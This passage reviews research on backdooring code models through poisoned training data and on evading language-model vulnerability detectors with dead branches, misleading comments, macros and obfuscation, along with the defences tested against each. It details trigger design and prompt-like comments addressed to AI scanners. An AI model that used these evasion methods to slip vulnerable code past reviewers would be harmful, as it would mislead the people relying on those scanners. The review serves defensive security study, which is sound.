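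CodeDetector, the defence Li and colleagues developed alongside their attack, looks for the trigger itself. It trains a model on the suspect data, finds the words that most influence the model's output, and inserts each one into a set of test programs. If the model's performance falls by at least 30%, CodeDetector treats the word as part of a trigger and discards every training example that contains it. It found all the examples poisoned with dead code, and 73.5% of the examples it discarded were poisoned. Since only 2% of the data was poisoned, the defender would lose less than 1% of the clean examples.

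Testing one word at a time can detect a trigger that is a strange variable name, but not one made of common words. *Show Me Your Code! Kill Code Poisoning* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tried CodeDetector's method on a condition like the one with `sin(0.52)`. The most influential single word was `sin`, and inserting it lowered the model's F1 score by only 0.01, far too little for the method to flag it.

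### Looking for unnatural code

Sun and colleagues built KillBadCode, a detector that doesn't need to train a model on the poisoned data. Instead, it trains a simple language model on a small amount of clean code to predict each token from the few before it. Perplexity measures how badly such a model predicts a text, so unusual code has a high perplexity. KillBadCode deletes each token in turn and records how much the perplexity falls. Deleting a normal token can also lower the perplexity of a single program, so the detector adds up each token's effect over the whole collection. It then discards every example that contains one of the tokens with the largest total falls.

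In 20 tests covering four tasks and both dead-code and renaming triggers, KillBadCode on average found 100% of the poisoned examples and wrongly discarded 8.3% of the clean ones. That false-alarm rate would be too high for a virus scanner, but someone collecting training data can often do without one clean program in twelve.

Ordinary programs also contain dead code, which a detector of this kind could mistake for a trigger. Sun and colleagues compared 20 programs containing dead code inserted by an attacker with 20 clean programs that already contained dead code. The inserted code raised perplexity by 0.150, while the existing dead code lowered it by 0.267, because programmers write it to fit its surroundings. Dead-code elimination removes both kinds, regardless of their effect on perplexity.

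*Beyond Natural Language Perplexity* (Tsai, Yu and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to whole lines. Its detector, DEPA, uses the language model CodeLlama to measure a program's perplexity with each line left out in turn. In effect, DEPA flags a line if leaving it out brings the perplexity more than 1.5 standard deviations below the average of these measurements. Suppose leaving out any of the first nine lines of a ten-line program gives a perplexity of 8, and leaving out the tenth gives 5. The average is 7.7 and the standard deviation is 0.9, so the threshold is 7.7 − 1.5 × 0.9 = 6.35, and DEPA flags the tenth line.

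DEPA would flag the line even if the difference were far smaller. If leaving out the tenth line gave 7.9, the average would be 7.99, the standard deviation 0.03 and the threshold 7.945. A clean program often has one line that stands out slightly, which may explain why DEPA is much better at locating the trigger than at deciding whether a program has one. Its precision in locating poisoned code was 85%, but its F1 score for separating poisoned programs from clean ones was 0.28. With 5% of the programs poisoned, flagging every program would score about 0.10. Moving the threshold to 1.9 standard deviations below the average improved the F1 score to 0.45.

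Tsai and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew about DEPA and searched for triggers it would miss. On one collection of short Python programs, this attack reduced DEPA's F1 score to 0.19 and its precision in locating the trigger to 70%.

### Triggers made of live code

An attacker can avoid inserting anything. Ye, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models*, use a rare way of writing something that the program already does. For example, this loop:

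```
for (i = 0; i < n; i++) {
    show(i);
}
```

becomes:

```
i = 0;
for (;;) {
    if (i >= n) break;
    show(i);
    i++;
}
```

Both loops do the same thing, and the second contains no dead code, so dead-code elimination has nothing to delete. Fewer than 2% of the C programs in a large public collection contain a loop of the second form. The form needs to be rare because the model has to learn to associate it with the wrong label. When 60% of the clean programs already contained the trigger pattern, the average success rate fell below 50%.

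The researchers listed 25 coding-style patterns of nine types, including ways to name variables, increase a counter and write a loop. With 5% of the data poisoned, the attack succeeded more than 93% of the time on all four main tasks. With 1% poisoned, it succeeded on 70.5% of defective programs, compared with 99.8% for a dead-code trigger. The model evidently learns a strange block of code more easily than a strange style.

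Normalisation is the natural defence, and Ye and colleagues tested a simple form of it that converts one feature of every program to a single style. They used the loop above as the trigger and poisoned 5% of the data:

| Style imposed on all programs | Backdoor success |
|---|---|
| None | 89.1% |
| A different form of `for` loop | 7.2% |
| `while` loops | 89.0% |
| The trigger's own form | 99.2% |

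The defence worked when it replaced the trigger with another pattern of the same type. Imposing `while` loops had no effect, although one might expect it to change this trigger too. Ye and colleagues treat the choice between `for` and `while` as a separate type from the layout of a `for` loop, so their conversion presumably left the trigger's layout in place. The last result is puzzling because, if every training program had the trigger's form, that form could no longer distinguish the poisoned ones, and the backdoor should have weakened.

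A defender who doesn't know the trigger could impose one style for each of the nine types. The attacker would then need a pattern outside the list, and Ye and colleagues suggest several, such as recursion where most programmers would use a loop. An attacker can also combine two patterns so that one remains if the defender removes the other. In one test, a trigger that combined the unusual loop with an unusual way to increase a counter succeeded 81.3% of the time on average. It succeeded 79.6% of the time with only the loop left and 26.5% with only the counter left.

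### Dead and live triggers under the same defences

Ye and colleagues also used ten language models to rewrite 100 poisoned examples of each kind in a standard style. Like normalisation, this can change live code. On average, the rewriting destroyed 98.6% of the dead-code triggers and 63.5% of the live ones. Llama 3 destroyed the most live triggers (76.7%) and a version of Qwen2.5 the fewest (48.2%), although in the paper's text Ye and colleagues call the Qwen model the most effective. Rewriting millions of programs this way would be expensive.

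The same paper compares the two kinds of trigger under two other defences. Four automatic detectors, among them spectral signatures, examined data in which 10% of the examples were poisoned. Two groups of ten people with a computing background also looked for poisoned examples by hand:

| Defence | Dead code | Live code |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting by a language model: triggers destroyed | 98.6% | 63.5% |
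| Four detectors, CodeT5: poisoned examples found | 52.1% | 18.4% |
| Four detectors, StarCoder: poisoned examples found | 62.0% | 21.1% |
| People who knew about backdoors in image models: examples found | 92% | 42% |
| People who knew about backdoors in language models: examples found | 100% | 50% |

On average, live triggers survived detection better in every row, but on StarCoder, spectral signatures found 30.3% of the live triggers and only 23.2% of the dead ones. The comparison favours live code because the dead-code trigger was a fixed block of logging statements, which is easy to spot. Inserted code can be much harder to find. When Li and colleagues had a language model write a different snippet to suit each program, CodeDetector found only 40.8% of the poisoned examples.

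Triggers in live code don't always survive either. CodeDetector found every example in which Li and colleagues had renamed a variable or method, or replaced a constant such as 20 with `(4+6)*2`. Normalisation could undo both changes by replacing names with numbered placeholders and evaluating constant expressions. The loops that Ye and colleagues used are harder to find because they use ordinary words in a slightly unusual order.

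Ye and colleagues say that static analysis can remove dead-code triggers, but they don't include it in their comparison. They therefore don't run the most direct test, which would apply the same dead-code elimination to both kinds of trigger and then measure the backdoor.

### Choosing which examples to poison

Attackers are also less likely to be detected if they poison fewer examples. Lee, Tsai and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring*, look for the examples that teach the trigger best. They briefly train their own model on partly poisoned data. For each candidate, they measure how strongly the model favours the attacker's answer with the trigger in place and with it masked. A large difference means that the trigger, rather than something else in the program, is driving the answer. They keep the candidates with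 the largest differences, replace the others with new ones, and repeat this ten times.

The next table shows the results for defect detection with 0.1% of the data poisoned, which is about 21 programs. Even a model without a backdoor labels more than half of these defective programs "not defective" by mistake, so the first column is the baseline:

| Trigger | No poisoning | Random examples | Chosen examples |
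|---|---|---|---|
| Dead: condition that is always false | 56.7% | 60.6% | 70.7% |
| Dead: varied conditions | 55.8% | 58.3% | 73.9% |
| Dead: assertion that is always true | 50.8% | 57.4% | 61.1% |
| Live: renamed function | 63.4% | 89.2% | 92.8% |
| Live: constant written as a calculation | 58.1% | 53.8% | 61.3% |

The results varied by several points from run to run, so small differences mean little, but choosing the examples clearly helped with the first two triggers. The renamed function was the easiest trigger to learn and the rewritten constant was one of the hardest. Both are live code, so whether a trigger runs does not determine how easily a model learns it.

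Lee and colleagues did not test any defences, but their results show how thorough a cleaner of training data has to be. Suppose an attacker poisons 5% of the data with the always-false condition, and a cleaner removes it from nine tenths of those examples. The trigger remains in 0.5% of the data, and at that poisoning rate the attack succeeded 92.9% of the time even when the examples to poison were chosen at random. The same cleaner would be far more effective if applied to the trained model's inputs, where it would stop the backdoor from activating in nine out of ten programs containing the trigger.

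## Dead branches and language models that look for vulnerabilities

An attacker can also use dead code against a language model without access to the model's training data. Many software projects now have a language model check each proposed change for vulnerabilities before accepting it. The person who submits the change controls everything in it, including comments, names and branches that never run, and the model reads all of it.

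Luze Sun, Alina Oprea and Eric Wong measured how much such text matters in *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors*. They took 5,000 C and C++ functions that public datasets list as vulnerable and asked six language models to label each one "vulnerable" or "benign". They then added misleading text to the functions that a model had labelled correctly, and asked again. The text went into one of five places, four of which appear in this harmless function:

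```
#define BLUE_SKY 1
/* red boat */
int area(int width, int height) {
#ifdef NEVER_SET
    puts("grey stone");
#endif
    if (0) {
        puts("green tree");
    }
    return width * height;
}
```

The first line defines a macro, an abbreviation that the compiler expands wherever it occurs, but nothing here uses it. The second line is a comment. The `#ifdef` block takes effect only if `NEVER_SET` is defined, and the `if (0)` branch is unreachable code. The fifth place is the name of a live variable.

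The researchers used gradients to choose the text, much as DAMP does to choose variable names, but they wanted text that would work on many functions. They searched for it on ten functions, using a model they could run themselves, and then tried it unchanged on the six target models.

### How often a dead branch changed the answer

The attack success rate covers only the vulnerable functions that a model had detected before the change. Sun, Oprea and Wong measured false alarms on a separate set of 500 safe functions:

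| Model | Vulnerable functions detected | False alarms | Dead-branch success | Complete resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeAstra | 69.1% | 70.0% | 72.12% | 5.00% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 22.4% | 11.0% | 63.15% | 0.62% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 31.0% | 16.8% | 59.79% | 0.32% |
| GPT-4o | 46.0% | 36.2% | 19.09% | 13.00% |
| GPT-5-mini | 73.6% | 54.4% | 17.58% | 55.96% |
| StarCoder2-15B | 99.0% | not reported | 1.58% | 12.28% |

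StarCoder2 labelled 99% of the functions "vulnerable", which may explain its strong result. A model that always gave that answer would do even better, because no added text could change it. CodeAstra flagged safe functions as often as vulnerable ones, so it had not necessarily detected the flaw in a function before a dead branch changed its answer.

Some of the functions may not be vulnerable. Sun, Oprea and Wong note that two of their three source datasets, BigVul and DiverseVul, contain wrong labels. These two supplied 2,000 of the 5,000 functions. If a function is safe, a model that changes its answer from "vulnerable" to "benign" has corrected a mistake.

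Complete resistance is the share of detected vulnerabilities that a model still detects under each of the five attacks. Suppose a model detects ten vulnerabilities. Misleading comments hide six, a dead branch hides one more, and the other attacks hide none of the remaining three. Complete resistance is then 30%. Testing a sixth attack could lower this figure but not raise it.

Complete resistance assumes an attacker who can try every kind of change, so it shows little about dead branches alone. GPT-4o resisted the dead branch, the least effective of the five attacks on it, about 81% of the time. Its complete resistance was only 13%, mainly because text in disabled `#ifdef` blocks succeeded 71.6% of the time and text in comments 65.5%.

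An attacker with a full copy of the target model can tailor the text to that model. This raised the success rate of dead branches to 97.5% against CodeAstra, 86.7% against Llama3.1-8B and 32.9% against StarCoder2. Of the 3,454 vulnerabilities that CodeAstra had detected, it still detected only 4 under every one of the five attacks.

The choice of text matters in comments. The chosen text succeeded 91.5% of the time, compared with 13.2% for random text of the same length. Sun, Oprea and Wong did not try random text in dead branches, so their results don't show how much of the effect there came from the words and how much from the extra branch.

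### Three defences

The first defence was a preprocessing step that strips comments and the preprocessor directives that create macros and `#ifdef` blocks. It reduced the success rate of adversarial text in those three places to zero, but had no effect on dead branches or renamed identifiers.

Stripping also changed the models' answers on functions that nobody had attacked. Llama3.1-8B detected 1,552 of the vulnerable functions before stripping and 1,685 after, while its false alarms rose only from 84 to 90 out of 500. GPT-4o's false alarms fell from 36.2% to 29.8%. A defender who strips code therefore can't rely on accuracy figures measured on unstripped code, although stripping did not make these models worse overall.

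The second defence, randomised smoothing, makes five copies of a function, randomly renames up to two variables in each, and takes a majority vote of the model's answers. The researchers tested it only against attacks that change names, where it helped little. The attack's success rate fell from 43.5% to 34.6% on Llama3.1-8B, from 85.4% to 82.7% on CodeAstra and from 16.3% to 14.6% on StarCoder2.

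For the third defence, they trained Llama3.1-8B further on attacked functions with the correct labels. They then searched for new misleading text, so that the model could not succeed just by remembering the old text:

| Place of the text | Success before training | Success after training |
|---|---|---|
| Disabled `#ifdef` block | 99.03% | 0% |
| Comment | 42.01% | 0.16% |
| Macro | 65.46% | 16.91% |
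| Dead branch | 86.66% | 68.20% |
| Variable name | 43.49% | 89.56% |

The model learned to ignore text in comments and disabled blocks, but dead branches still misled it easily, and names misled it much more easily than before. Complete resistance rose only from 0.13% to 3.88%. The training also reduced detection of unaltered vulnerable functions from 31.0% to 24.7%.

### What a compiler would have removed

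None of these defences tried to delete the dead branch. A compiler would have removed it, along with the misleading text, and a source-code cleaner that did the same would normally have left the model with the original function. The dead branches therefore survived only weak cleaning, which is little evidence that they would survive dead-code elimination.

The defender can't simply compile the code and give the model the output, though. These models read source code, while a compiler produces machine code without the comments and most of the names. The code may also fail to compile, because a scanner often receives only a single function or a changed file, without the type definitions, library headers and build settings that the compiler needs.

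Sun, Oprea and Wong had the same difficulty when they checked their own changes. Most public collections of vulnerable functions leave out the surrounding program, so the researchers looked for new syntax errors with Tree-sitter, a parser that tolerates missing definitions. For a stricter test, they selected 2,000 functions that GCC could compile with a few standard headers. CodeAstra had detected 1,434 of these, and all 1,434 still compiled after the researchers added a dead branch.

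A parser is also enough to remove an `if (0)` branch. The cleaner can look for a condition that is a literal zero and delete the block it guards. It first has to check that nothing jumps into the block, because C allows a `goto` to enter a block without evaluating the condition.

Other conditions require more of the program:

```
if (SHOW_CLOCK) {
    show_clock();
}
```

The value of `SHOW_CLOCK` may be set in another file or in the build command. It may also differ between builds, so that the clock appears in one company's version but not in another's. A cleaner that deletes the block because it is dead in one build could hide a vulnerability that affects users of the other. Deleting disabled `#ifdef` blocks carries the same risk. An attacker could also replace the zero with an opaque predicate, which a parser can't resolve.

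Existing scanners already lose live code in this way. *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet* (Evron, 2026) examines 12 open-source scanners that use language models, most of them alongside ordinary program analysis. Some start from the entry points they expect a program to have and discard any function they can't reach from there. If a framework calls a function directly, for instance to run a background task, the scanner may treat it as dead and never pass it to the model. A scanner that collects code while the project compiles will also miss whatever that build leaves out.

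The user often can't tell that this has happened, because the report looks the same as one for a program without vulnerabilities. Evron recommends keeping code in the scan when its status is uncertain and listing everything the scanner skipped. For a cleaner, that would mean deleting an `if (0)` branch but keeping a function that seems to have no callers.

### Misleading comments

Comments are easier to remove than dead branches, because a comment never affects what a C program does, but removing them may not help a model find vulnerabilities. Thornton (2026), in *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, wrote 100 short vulnerable programs and added comments that falsely described the code as safe. The comments had no statistically significant effect on any of eight models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. Claude's detection rate was 95% without the comments and 94%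 with them.

Stripping the comments lowered the detection rate of one model, DeepSeek Chat, from 93% to 89%. Its rate was also 89% before Thornton added any comments, so the false claims had, if anything, slightly helped it. Giving the models a conventional static analyser's warnings worked better than stripping and raised the average detection rate to 96.9%. This may partly reflect the choice of programs, since Thornton had confirmed beforehand that such analysers could detect every flaw.

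Thornton wrote the comments in advance and did not revise them. In *ALIBI*, Wu and Nita-Rotaru (2026) adapted comments to a detector's answers and misled four detectors more than 90% of the time. They found that filtering comments before detection was the most effective defence. Their detectors used older or smaller models, the strongest of them GPT-4o, so the difference from Thornton's results could come from the adaptation, the models or both.

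Attackers already try this outside the laboratory. In March 2026 the internet company Cloudflare found a script on its platform with thousands of lines addressed to AI systems, all in comments. The script tunnelled traffic in a way that Cloudflare regards as abuse of the platform. For *Adversarial deception* (2026), Cloudflare added similar notices to 100 scripts it knew to be malicious or abusive and tested seven models on them. A few notices lowered one model's detection rate from 90% to 67%, but a thousand made several models more likely to flag the scripts.

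File size affected detection more than the notices did. The models detected nearly all malicious scripts smaller than 500 kilobytes but only 12% to 18% of those above 3 megabytes, which often contained large, legitimate libraries. Cloudflare recommends removing comments, replacing variable names with neutral ones and giving the model a script's own code before library code. Dead-code elimination might also help, because programs often use only part of a library, but Cloudflare did not test it.

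### Newer models and other kinds of disguise

The newest model that Sun, Oprea and Wong tested, GPT-5-mini, dates from August 2025, and all six are weaker than the strongest models of late 2026. Tests on other disguises suggest that newer models are much harder to mislead. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) compares three models on vulnerable code that someone had rewritten to avoid detection:

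| Model | Code rewritten to evade static analysis | Code rewritten to evade GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 36.0% | 12.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 94.7% | 94.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.3% | 88.7% |

The table shows the share that each model judged correctly without any hint about the flaw. GPT-5 mini may have scored high partly because it readily flags code. In the previous test, it wrongly flagged more than half of the safe functions. When the researchers named the flaw and asked whether the code contained it, both newer models scored at least 98%.

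Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Study of Code Obfuscation Against LLM-based Vulnerability Detection*, tested 19 ways of disguising a program on 15 models. One was inserting opaque predicates, without text chosen to mislead the model. On 128 smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain, this hardly affected the strongest models. The detection rate fell from 83% to 80% for DeepSeek-V3, from 78% to 76% for DeepSeek-R1 and from 89% to 88% for o3-mini. This suggests that an extra branch does little by itself and that the misleading text caused much of the effect in the `if (0)` study, although the two studies used different models and programs.

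Some disguises helped the models find flaws they had missed before. The most damaging disguise was virtualisation, which translates a program into instructions for a small interpreter and includes the interpreter in the file. On the C and C++ programs, it hid about 80% of the flaws the models had found before. The translated program is live code, so dead-code elimination would not restore the original. The coding agents GitHub Copilot and Codex, which ran on versions of GPT-5, found more flaws than the models alone, but virtualisation still made them miss some.

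### Agents that can test their answers

An agent with the right tools can search for where a value comes from, compile the code or run it, so it doesn't have to judge a program by its text alone. In *Capture the Flags*, Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues (2026) tested 13 combinations of models and settings on security exercises in which the agent has to exploit a flaw to find a hidden piece of text. They generated many versions of each exercise, with different code but the same behavior. Renaming and inserted code had little effect on the agents, but combinations of changes and deeper obfuscation reduced their success.

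*Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis* (Zhu, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter measure of success. Each agent received a whole project and had to produce an input that crashed the vulnerable version but not the repaired one, so it couldn't succeed by calling everything vulnerable. In this study, defenders disguised the code to protect software from attackers' agents.

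They compared fixed obfuscations of the kind earlier studies used, such as renaming and unreachable code, with changes that programmers make in ordinary maintenance, such as moving repeated code into a shared function. They recompiled each altered project, ran its tests and checked that the flaw was still there. GPT-5.6 Sol, working through Codex, succeeded 63.3% of the time on the original projects, 49.7% after the fixed obfuscations and 36.8% after the maintenance changes. Combining two or three maintenance changes lowered its success rate to as little as 20%.

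In another test, Zhu and colleagues told the agent which change they had made so it could try to undo it. This raised its success rate by 25.9 percentage points on the fixed obfuscations but by only 3.5 points on the maintenance changes. The test must have started from a lower rate than the 49.7% above, since adding 25.9 points to that would exceed the rate for the original code. Even with four times the usual budget, the agent's success rate on the altered projects remained 19.8 points below its rate on the originals.

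The figures for fixed obfuscations show that current agents can undo much of this kind of obfuscation once they know what to look for. They combine several kinds of change, so they don't isolate the effect of unreachable code. A cleaner that removes `if (0)` is already written to find that pattern. Moving repeated code into a shared function leaves all of it live, so dead-code elimination would have nothing to remove.
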